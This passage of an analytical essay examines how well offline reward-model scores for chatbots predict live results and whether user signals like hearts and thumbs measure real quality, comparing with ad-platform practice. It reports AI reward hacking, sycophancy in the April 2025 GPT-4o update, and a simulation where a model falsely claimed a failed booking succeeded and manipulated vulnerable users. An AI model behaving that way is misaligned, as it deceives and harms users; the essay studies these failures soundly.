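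The Bing experiment suggests a design that requires fewer tests. A developer could randomly vary one setting, such as the weight on P[Love] when the chatbot picks among four candidates, and use the logs to estimate results for many other weights. If every weight between 0.05 and 0.25 would lead to the same response to a message, the user's reaction counts for all of them, just as one page of ads counted for a range of reserves. This works for selection at serving time, but changing the weight during reinforcement learning produces a different policy, which may write responses that the old one would almost never have written.

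Exploration is also riskier in a chatbot than in advertising, because a poorly chosen answer may mislead someone about a medicine, while a poorly chosen ad wastes space on the page. Even in advertising, Bottou and colleagues excluded some options from exploration, such as ad placements known to attract fraud. A chatbot should likewise apply its safety filters before the random choice, although its logs will then contain no evidence about the responses those filters remove.

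Paying annotators to judge randomly chosen outputs avoids part of this problem. The laboratory draws the sample, so it knows each output's probability of selection. Annotators judge every item they receive, including candidates that no user ever saw, and they don't carry over the user's mood because they read the conversation afterwards. But they don't know what the user needed, and they judge quality rather than predict hearts, so their labels can't replace exploration for calibrating a model that predicts user signals.

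Paid labels could also supply the information ImplicitRM lacks. Suppose annotators review random samples of factual answers and casual replies and approve of 60% of each, while users copy 54% of factual answers and 3% of casual replies. If annotators' approval matches users' satisfaction, t, the probability that a satisfied user copies a response, must be 90% for factual answers and 5% for casual replies. With 400 labels per task, the approval rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether users rarely copy a task's responses because they dislike them or because they rarely copy even the ones they like. The laboratory would have to collect new labels when its users change, since their copying habits can shift even if the quality of the answers stays the same.

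## Whether offline scores predict live results

A laboratory can correct its reward model for biased labels and still release a worse chatbot. The reward model scores replies to stored prompts, while users hold whole conversations with the new chatbot. Ad engineers have a similar problem, because their logs contain only clicks on ads that an older model chose. They therefore use offline results to choose which models to test live.

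### How ad teams release a model

McMahan and colleagues describe logged data as the cheapest way to evaluate a click model, and live traffic as important but more expensive. Cautious teams move from logged data to live traffic in stages, though not every team uses every stage.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Scores past displays with the old and new models | Worse predictions, overall or on a slice |
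| Shadow test | Lets the new model score live requests while the old one still chooses the ads | Missing or outdated inputs, slow responses |
| Small live test | Lets the new model choose ads for a small random group of users | Changes in clicks, revenue and user behavior |
| Expansion | Raises the new model's share of traffic in steps | Overload, and effects that appear only at scale |
| Holdback | Keeps a small random group on the old version for weeks or months | Effects that fade or build up, and the total effect of several releases |

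Live tests need a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative change in a click-through rate of 5%, each group needs about three million displays, which a large ad platform collects quickly. A chatbot whose users heart 0.1% of messages needs about 1.6 million messages per group to detect a 10% relative change in that rate, and about 160 million to detect a 1% change. A chatbot developer therefore has more reason than an ad platform to want a reliable offline forecast.

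### Offline gains that disappeared

*How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a DoorDash model for restaurant ads that had more than 40 new input features. Its AUC was 2.1% higher than the baseline's on logged data but 1.8% lower in a shadow test.

To find the cause, the team took the displays from the shadow test, rebuilt their features with the offline process and ran the model again. The AUC was 2.05% above the baseline. Users, ads and clicks were the same in both runs, so the difference had to come from the features. In training, the team had paired each display with the previous day's feature values, but the live values were mostly two to three days old. The live database also kept old entries when the pipeline produced no new value. For one important feature, these old entries made up 46% of the values the model received.

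Song and colleagues then built training sets with delays of one to four days and chose the delay that best matched live performance. This reduced the gap between offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%. They consider logging the exact values used in live predictions a better long-term solution because it also addresses the remaining gap, though it slows development.

At Pinterest, Cheng, Wang and colleagues investigated new models that predict purchases and other conversions. These models select which ads reach a slower, more precise ranking model and then the auction. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of their account, the new models had 20–45% lower prediction error offline and better calibration at every level of predicted conversion rate. But in live tests, the advertisers' cost per conversion stayed the same or got slightly worse.

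The Pinterest team first checked whether the new model performed poorly because the old one controlled most of the traffic. They raised the new model's share from about 20% to 70%, but its calibration didn't improve. They then found several groups of features in the training logs that had never reached the live model. The live system also compared user and ad representations from different versions of the model, which hurt complex models more than simple ones.

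Fixing these faults didn't guarantee a live gain. An earlier-stage model can only help if it sends better ads to the next stage than before, and on some parts of the site it already sent nearly all the ads that would win. Of several versions with strong offline results, only one or two clearly did better live, and those versions had sent more of the eventual winners to the next stage. Similarly, in best-of-n, a better reward model can't improve the result much if the policy's candidates are all equally good or equally bad.

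Anil and colleagues also warn that a promising click model may lose its advantage when engineers retrain it for production, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that choose different ads. Similarly, an A/B test of two chatbot policies compares two particular training runs, so a laboratory that wants to know which of two training methods is better should train at least two policies with each.

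In *150 successful machine learning models*, Bernardi and colleagues (2019) similarly conclude from about 150 applications at the travel company Booking.com that a model's performance is not the same as its business performance. However, Anil and colleagues report that one offline measure, AUC computed separately for each query, correlates well with the overall performance of Google's ad system. This measure compares only ads that compete for the same query, much as pairwise accuracy compares responses to the same prompt.

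A chatbot can also differ between evaluation and live use, for example in its system prompt, its sampling settings, or how much of the conversation it receives. To detect this with a test like DoorDash's, the developer could send the same stored conversations to the evaluation copy and the live system, then check whether the reward model gives their replies the same average score.

### The P[Love] backtest

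*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* tests whether Meta's P[Love] model could have predicted the results of earlier releases. For each of ten versions of the Meta AI chatbot, the team generated replies to the same 10,000 user prompts and averaged their P[Love] scores. They compared these averages with the changes in the rate of hearts they had measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, and the team concluded that P[Love] could be used to block releases that would reduce the rate of hearts.

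Ten versions are enough to rule out chance as the explanation. If the versions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. They probably aren't fully independent, because successive versions of a chatbot tend to share data and training methods.

Forecasts can correlate highly with live results and still be the wrong size. A model that predicts changes of −30%, 0% and +30% when the true changes are −10%, 0% and +10% has a correlation of 1. P[Love]'s raw scores can be more than 20 times the live heart rate without lowering the correlation. To forecast the size of a change, Meta would need the slope of the line through the ten points, which readers can't calculate from the published graph because its axes have no numbers.

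Small changes are also hard to forecast. With a correlation of 0.95, the typical error is about 0.31 times the standard deviation of the live changes, since √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. When the predicted improvement is only as large as this typical error, the heart rate will fall about one time in six. An A/B test with a million prompts per version measures the relative change in a 0.1% heart rate with a standard error of about 4.5%. If the ten earlier tests were this size, a correlation of 0.95 would be likely only if the live changes had a standard deviation of at least 14%. The backtest is therefore good evidence that P[Love] can distinguish large changes, but weak evidence about changes of a few percent.

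None of the ten versions had been directly optimized for P[Love], so their training was not especially likely to exploit its errors. The later A/B test of policies trained on P[Love] provides a limited check. Two policies had average scores 18% and 33% higher than the baseline, and their heart rates were 9.7% and 28% higher. Both predictions fall within the confidence intervals for the live changes, 0.7% to 18.7% for the first policy and 18.7% to 37.4% for the second, so the forecasts may have been accurate, but the first may also have been far too high.

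The team found similarly high correlations for several other user signals. They warn that long-term signals such as user retention can be much harder to predict.

### Win rates before launch

Nie and colleagues compared each version of Meta's social chatbots with its predecessor before the public launch. Annotators chatted with a character and chose between the two versions' replies at each turn. Separately, the team counted how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply. The table shows these results in percent, along with how often annotators preferred each version to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The third column is a calculation explained below.

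| Version | Reward model's win rate | Expected human win rate | Actual human win rate | Human win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 38.5 |
| V3 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| V4 | 57.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 39.6 |
| V5 | 57.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| V6 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 44.5 |
| V7 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 46.2 |

On average, the reward model scored the new version higher 56.3% of the time, and people preferred it 51.3% of the time. The reward model's win rate is about five times as far from 50%, but this doesn't by itself show that the model exaggerates the improvement. A win rate counts a lead of a hundredth of a point the same as a lead of three points, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model would usually have a win rate further from 50% than people do.

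If the reward model prefers the new reply in a share w of the pairs, and people agree with each of its choices with probability a, then

expected human win rate = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

In Meta's separate annotation experiment, a reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time. With a = 60%, the formula gives the third column, which also averages 51.3%. So the gap between the reward model and people is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

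The close match is partly luck. Meta's later reward models were right on only 50–55% of interactive pairs from batches collected after their training, and with a = 55% the expected average would be 50.6%. Agreement may also be lower when the reward model scores the new reply higher, since training pushes the policy toward replies that the reward model overrates. The expected and human win rates don't rise and fall together from version to version, but the human win rates are so close to each other that chance could hide a relationship. With 1,000 comparisons per version, each human win rate would have a standard error of 1.6 points. A direct test of calibration would compare the human win rate with the average of σ(gap), the reward model's predicted probability that the new reply wins.

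Treating the count as a probability causes larger errors over several releases. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of successive improvements can be added. V2 won 38.5% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. Starting from there and adding the log-odds of the reward model's win rates for V3 to V7 gives V7 a predicted win rate of 71% against GPT-4o. Using the human win rates instead gives 45%, close to the actual 46%.

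Small live tests of V2, V3 and V4 suggest that even slight preferences can matter. People preferred these versions to their predecessors only 50.2% to 51.3% of the time, yet engagement depth rose by 2.1% to 3.2%. V4's engagement gain could be due to chance.

### Eight live releases and a ceiling of 65%

After the launch, Nie and colleagues usually gave the new and old versions 10% of traffic each and compared engagement over seven days. The table shows the reward model's win rates on prompts from internal testers and from users, followed by the live changes. All figures are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

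| Version | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7 | 52.2 | −0.38 | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| V9 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 1.73 | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 65.8 | 63.7 | 2.09 | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| V11 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 4.47 | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | 43.7 | 70.7 | 0.05 | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 2.12 | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
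| V14 | 57.3 | 68.1 | 8.8 | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | 50.3 | 55.7 | 0.41 | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but in their detailed results only six did. Each measure rose in seven versions, but not the same seven, because breadth fell slightly for V8. Five of the gains in each measure were statistically significant.

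V12 had the highest win rate on user prompts but was the only version to reduce engagement depth. On internal prompts, the reward model gave V11 a higher win rate. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model. They now treat a large difference between the win rates on user and internal prompts as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%.

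The eight releases provide little support for the 65% ceiling. V11, V12 and V14 exceeded it on user prompts, but only V12 failed, and V11 and V14 were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but their own results put V14 at 68.1%. V10 also slightly exceeded 65% on internal prompts. Even if win rates had nothing to do with failure, the failed release would have had a three-in-eight chance of being among the three above the ceiling. A 70% ceiling would fit these data better because only V12 exceeded it, but the failed release would have the highest win rate by chance one time in eight.

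V12's failure is also uncertain, because its confidence interval for depth almost reaches zero. If eight releases had no real effect, the chance that at least one would appear to cause a significant decline is about 18%. V12 was clearly worse than V11 and V13 in its test, but we can't tell from the data exactly where more optimization starts to do harm.

The difference between the two win rates is a more convincing warning sign, at 27 percentage points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. But the evidence for this sign also comes from a single failure, and the team noticed the pattern afterwards. A second form of the reward model, which reads both replies together, also preferred V12 on user prompts, with a win rate of 66.8%. Both forms learned from the same preference data, so they may have shared the error.

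A fixed ceiling on the reward model's win rate also corresponds to different human win rates for different reward models. If people agree with a reward model's choices 60% of the time, a 65% win rate under that model corresponds to an expected human win rate of 53%. With 80% agreement, it corresponds to 59%. A laboratory with more reliable labels might therefore reject a real improvement if it copied Meta's ceiling.

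Across the eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the change in depth is only 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.76. Leaving out V12 raises it to 0.55. For breadth, the correlation is 0.50 with V12 and 0.85 without it. These results look much worse than P[Love]'s 0.95, but Meta's preference model was used for a harder task. It learned from annotators' choices, and the team compared its judgments with user engagement. The policies it judged had also been trained on its own scores, whereas P[Love] predicted hearts for versions that had not trained on its scores.

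The releases changed more than text quality. V9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over text-only versions and accounted for essentially all of that release's gain. In V10, the chatbot began adding images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues consider the main driver of engagement. The team also occasionally updated the evaluation prompts. These changes could explain some of the variation in how well win rates predicted engagement.

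Human comparisons before release might have caught V12's problem. At 60% agreement with human raters, V12's 70.7% win rate on user prompts implies an expected human win rate of 54.1%. About 1,200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. Nie and colleagues report human win rates only for versions before the launch.

If each version had become the baseline for the next and every effect had lasted, the changes in the table would compound to a 74% increase in depth and a 21% increase in breadth. But seven-day tests can't show whether users tire of a new style, and the team notes that model updates don't explain all of the growth in engagement. Keeping a small holdback group on V7 would have measured the combined effect directly, but those users would have missed later improvements, and the company would have had to keep applying safety fixes to an old model.

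### Reward-model benchmarks and trained policies

Laboratories often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, long before they have a policy to test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built RewardBench 2 partly to find out how well such scores predict later results. Benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with performance in best-of-n sampling. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model could still produce a poor policy if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to adapt the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished model.

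This difference makes sense because the reward model picks from a few existing responses in both best-of-n and the benchmark, while reinforcement learning changes the responses. Even for best-of-n, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can choose different responses.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores barely vary among the policy's own responses. A less accurate model with more varied scores can produce a better policy. A reward model may work well for one policy but give another policy's responses nearly equal scores, so no single benchmark ranking can be right for every policy.

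Meta's results also show that a reward model's accuracy on static pairs is a limited guide to live results. The reward models from September, October and November 2024 were each right on 72% to 73% of static pairs from their newest training batch. Judging by the dates, Meta probably trained both V11 and V12 with reward models from around this period, yet V11 was a clear success and V12 was a failure. General benchmarks were of little help in predicting that failure. V12 scored 85.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 85.2% for V11. Its score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 66.6% to 59.2%, but V14 scored even lower and did well with users.

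Benchmarks can still help developers discard weak reward models. Before building P[Love], Meta's team checked whether a reward model could learn from single responses labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. On a public dataset, this reduced preference accuracy by only about 3%. That made the approach worth trying, but the team needed the later live tests to learn how users would respond to a policy trained with it.

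### A log of predictions and results

A laboratory can find out how well its own offline scores predict live results by recording a forecast before each release:

1. Freeze a set of about 2,000 prompts that no model trains on. Add a second set from recent traffic for each release, because the frozen prompts will gradually become less typical.
2. Freeze one reward model as a judge, preferably trained on different labels from the model used in training. Continue to record the training reward model's scores as well, since a growing difference between the two can reveal over-optimization.
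3. Generate a reply to each prompt with the current and the new version, using the live system's settings. Record the average of σ(gap) as the predicted win rate, and separately record how often the judge prefers the new version.
4. Write down a predicted range for the human win rate and the live change before seeing either result. Also decide in advance which results would stop the release.
5. Ask people to judge about 1,200 randomly chosen pairs without telling them which version wrote which reply. Compare the human win rate with the predicted one for the same pairs, overall and on large slices.
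6. Run a small live test, expand in steps and keep a holdback group. Record the changes with their confidence intervals, including those for versions that the laboratory withdraws.
7. Store the prompts, replies, scores and model versions so that a future judge can score the old releases again.

Suppose the judge predicts a win rate of 56%, but people prefer the new version in 52.5% of 1,200 pairs. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the difference of 3.5 points is probably real. The actual gain over 50% was 2.5 points, about 40% of the predicted 6 points. If the judge predicts 58% for the next release, a reasonable first estimate is a human win rate of about 53%. Each new result improves the estimate of this ratio, and a sudden change in the ratio is a reason to pause the release.

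The log should also include versions with low predicted win rates, because a laboratory that never tests them can't learn whether those predictions are right. The laboratory can include some rejected versions in the human comparisons at little risk, and run small live tests on those that pass its safety checks.

Counting failures alone would take too long. After five releases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is still 45%. Lowering it to 10% takes about 30 releases without a failure, or nearly three years at Meta's pace of eight releases in nine months. Comparing the predicted and actual size of every change uses more of the information in each test, and the human comparisons can reveal a systematic error after the first few releases.

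## When the measured signal is not the goal

A developer whose forecasts match every live test still has to ask whether the results were good. If a reward model predicts that users will heart 0.13% of a new chatbot's messages and they do, the model is calibrated. Whether those hearts mean the chatbot served its users better is a question of validity, the relation between a signal and the quality it stands for. More heart data can't answer that question, because a hearted reply is recorded as a 1 whether it was useful or merely charming.

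The argument for optimizing live feedback runs roughly as follows:

1. The signal measures what the developer wants, such as satisfied users.
2. It still measures this after a policy has trained to produce it.
3. If the new policy does harm, the harm shows up during the live test.
4. Therefore, a reward model that is calibrated to live feedback is safe to optimize.

Each of the three premises can fail while calibration is perfect.

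### What hearts and thumbs measure

Meta's team chose hearts for P[Love] partly because users who give them tend to come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a regression of retention on several reactions, adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. Users counted as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. Hearts had the strongest positive association with retention, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative association.

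This regression compares users, so it doesn't show whether training the chatbot to reply differently would improve retention. Suppose a tenth of users give hearts freely and return 60% of the time, while the rest give fewer hearts and return 30% of the time, and the replies don't affect whether anyone returns. Hearts then predict retention well, but a policy that gets more hearts from the other users won't make them return more often. An A/B test that compared retention as well as hearts would distinguish this case from one in which better replies increase both.

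The team also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgments against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Users apparently give lower ratings when they notice harm. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations,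 and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### Users or annotators

Defenders of user signals reply that paid annotators' judgments are no better. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they judge answers they don't need themselves. A user who asked for a recipe knows whether it suited the ingredients in the fridge. On this view, a reward model trained on annotators' choices rewards the researchers' idea of a good answer.

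Critics hold that users reward sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt signals. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this claim on three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

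| User's claim | Chatbot Arena (users) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The last row supports the critics, since users favored agreement most where it was least appropriate. Users also favored agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while crowdworkers favored it less (2.9 against 12.5). But across all claims, crowdworkers favored agreement more than users did, and much of that agreement was with valid claims. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the differences don't come only from who was judging. Showing the same pairs to users and annotators would be a cleaner test.

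Training on annotators' preferences doesn't prevent a model's tone from drifting. Those preferences were the main reward for Meta's social chatbots, and Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 model generations. Emoji use also spiked in the V11 and V12 models, and the team had to change its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it.

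### What happened when Meta optimized for hearts

The P[Love] experiment is the clearest public test of whether hearts still mean the same thing when a policy optimizes for them, because the three policies differed only in the weight on P[Love].

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
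| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The team describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. Adding one point to every score would shrink the larger loss to 10%. The larger loss is more informative when stated as a difference of 0.25 points. If the helpfulness model is calibrated and the gap is similar across prompts, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the most heavily optimized policy's reply about 56% of the time.

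The two policies trained on P[Love] wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They also tended to close conversations, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The policy with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

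In the reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio still held, raising the share of these messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the rate of hearts by only about 2%, so the farewells explain little of the 28% gain. They do suggest that the policy had learned to produce features that merely correlate with hearts, as well as features that lead users to give them.

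Closing conversations early could also raise the measured rate without producing more hearts. Meta counted hearts per prompt, and users often give them at the end of a chat. If conversations have ten prompts each and 1% end with a heart, the rate is 0.1%. If conversations shorten to eight prompts, the rate rises by 25% to 0.125%, although users give the same number of hearts. Counting hearts per assigned user would remove this effect.

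The paper reports visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3. But the policy with a weight of 0.1 showed about 60% of the total rise in "bye" and only about 35% of the gain in hearts. The side effect may have grown faster than the benefit, though the gain in hearts at 0.1 is too uncertain for a firm comparison.

The published p-value of 0.034 understates that uncertainty. Meta assigned users to policies at random, but its significance test treated every prompt as independent, even though one person's reactions tend to resemble each other. If each user sends 20 prompts whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.02, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38, and the p-value rises to about 0.07. By contrast, the 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance grew about ninefold.

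### Slight preferences and strong optimization

Calibration can't prevent this kind of drift, because optimization can turn a slight, correctly measured preference into a large change in behavior. Suppose users choose a flattering reply over an honest one 55% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated reward model scores the flattering reply higher by log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4. If the original policy flattered users in 10% of its replies, the new one does so in 45%.

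A preference model trained on broader criteria may be less risky. Sharma and colleagues used one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more responses neither raised nor lowered the share of such answers by much, whereas choosing by raw thumbs ratings might have raised it.

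Simulations suggest that training directly on user feedback could teach a model to deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because reporting the error earned bad ratings.

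In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The policy learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only their harmful habits, giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users can easily miss this, because 98% of conversations look normal even if the policy harms every one of those users. The manipulative policies often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

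Adding safety data to the training mix had little effect on the manipulation but improved safety test results. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The task was easier in the simulation than it would be in reality, because the descriptions strongly implied which users were gullible or dependent. The simulation shows that ordinary training can produce such targeting, but it doesn't measure how often real users would give the feedback that leads to it.

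### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review.

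The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.25 points above a flattering one, and each of three additions scores the flattering reply 0.1 points above the honest one. The honest reply still scores higher overall with any one or two of the additions, but not with all three.

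Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although it had researched related problems. It chose the favorable measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

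The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models before release.

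The incident doesn't prove that thumbs ratings cause sycophancy, because OpenAI didn't isolate their effect. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before the query raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. The postmortem is stronger evidence about testing. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and they did, so it couldn't reveal that the model was too eager to please them.

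In later work at Meta, Nie and colleagues were more cautious and kept user signals out of reinforcement learning, partly because their thumbs-up model scored long answers higher than clarifying questions and rewarded flattery at the end of chats. They linked the flattery to the ChatGPT incident.

### Clicks, value and slow changes in users

Ad platforms have the same gap between what they measure and what they want. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's portal msn.com that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks went up at first, probably because confused users kept pressing the button expecting the old page. The increase shrank rapidly over the following days as users learned what the button did. A click model could have predicted the early clicks perfectly even though they were a sign of failure.

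Users can also learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied this ads blindness, and its opposite, on Google's search pages. Suppose extra ads immediately raise clicks by 10%, but users' willingness to click gradually falls by 15%, with a time constant of 60 days. After a week, the platform still gets about 8% more clicks than before, so a team relying on a seven-day A/B test would choose the extra ads. The gain disappears after about eight weeks and eventually becomes a loss of 6.5%.

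Running the same test for longer isn't enough, because other system updates and the seasons also change the treatment's immediate effect, often by more than the users' learning does. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) solves this by comparing groups that currently see the same version but have different histories. Google did this in two ways.

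- **Post-period.** One group of users, identified by browser cookies, gets version B for months while another gets version A. Both then get A. Any remaining difference between them must come from what they saw before.
- **Cookie-day comparison.** While the experiment is running, Google also gives B to a fresh random sample of A's users each day, for that day only. It compares them with the group that has had B all along. If the newcomers click 5.0% of ads and the long-term group clicks 4.6%, exposure to B has lowered users' willingness to click by 8%.

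The daily comparison lets engineers follow the change as it happens, while the post-period gives a result only at the end. Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' behavior approached a new level roughly exponentially. Whether users became more or less willing to click depended largely on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked.

Because each study took about three months, Google built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures of ad relevance and landing-page quality. In 2011, it changed its auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reports that this benefited users and the business.

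The size of such effects varies between platforms and outcomes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads that participants would have seen on Facebook, and time on the platform rose by only 6%. A chatbot developer can therefore use Google's method but would need to estimate the effects on its own product.

### Chatbot effects that a weeklong test would miss

Two randomized trials have followed chatbot users for several weeks and found different kinds of delayed effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people in Britain talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points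 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants who used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, and the month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Participants consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one. But its users ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. In a separate study, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot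 after trying all three.

Google's design could detect the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues found, because the signal changed with exposure. It would miss the effect on social satisfaction if the developer measured only ratings of the chatbot, which stayed favorable throughout. Developers therefore need to measure outcomes outside the conversation as well as run longer tests.

A long-term experiment for a chatbot could work as follows:

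1. Randomly assign users with accounts to the current policy or the new one for three months.
2. Each day, give the new policy to a small random sample of the other group for that day only, and compare their behavior with that of its long-term users.
3. Return everyone to the current policy for four weeks and compare the groups again.
4. Count every assigned user, including those who stop using the chatbot. Measure whether they return, whether they ask the same question again and whether they later say that the advice worked.
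5. Survey a random sample about reliance on the chatbot and satisfaction with other relationships, and have experts review conversations without knowing which policy wrote them.

This is easier with accounts than with cookies, which people can delete. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed long-term experiments for LinkedIn's members. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a partial precedent for the third step, assigned people to the companion chatbot Replika or to word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later how much each group had continued its activity.

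Conversation history complicates the daily comparison. Policies copy the style of earlier replies, so long-term users of the new policy may get different answers even if the users haven't changed. For this comparison, both groups should start new conversations with memory turned off.

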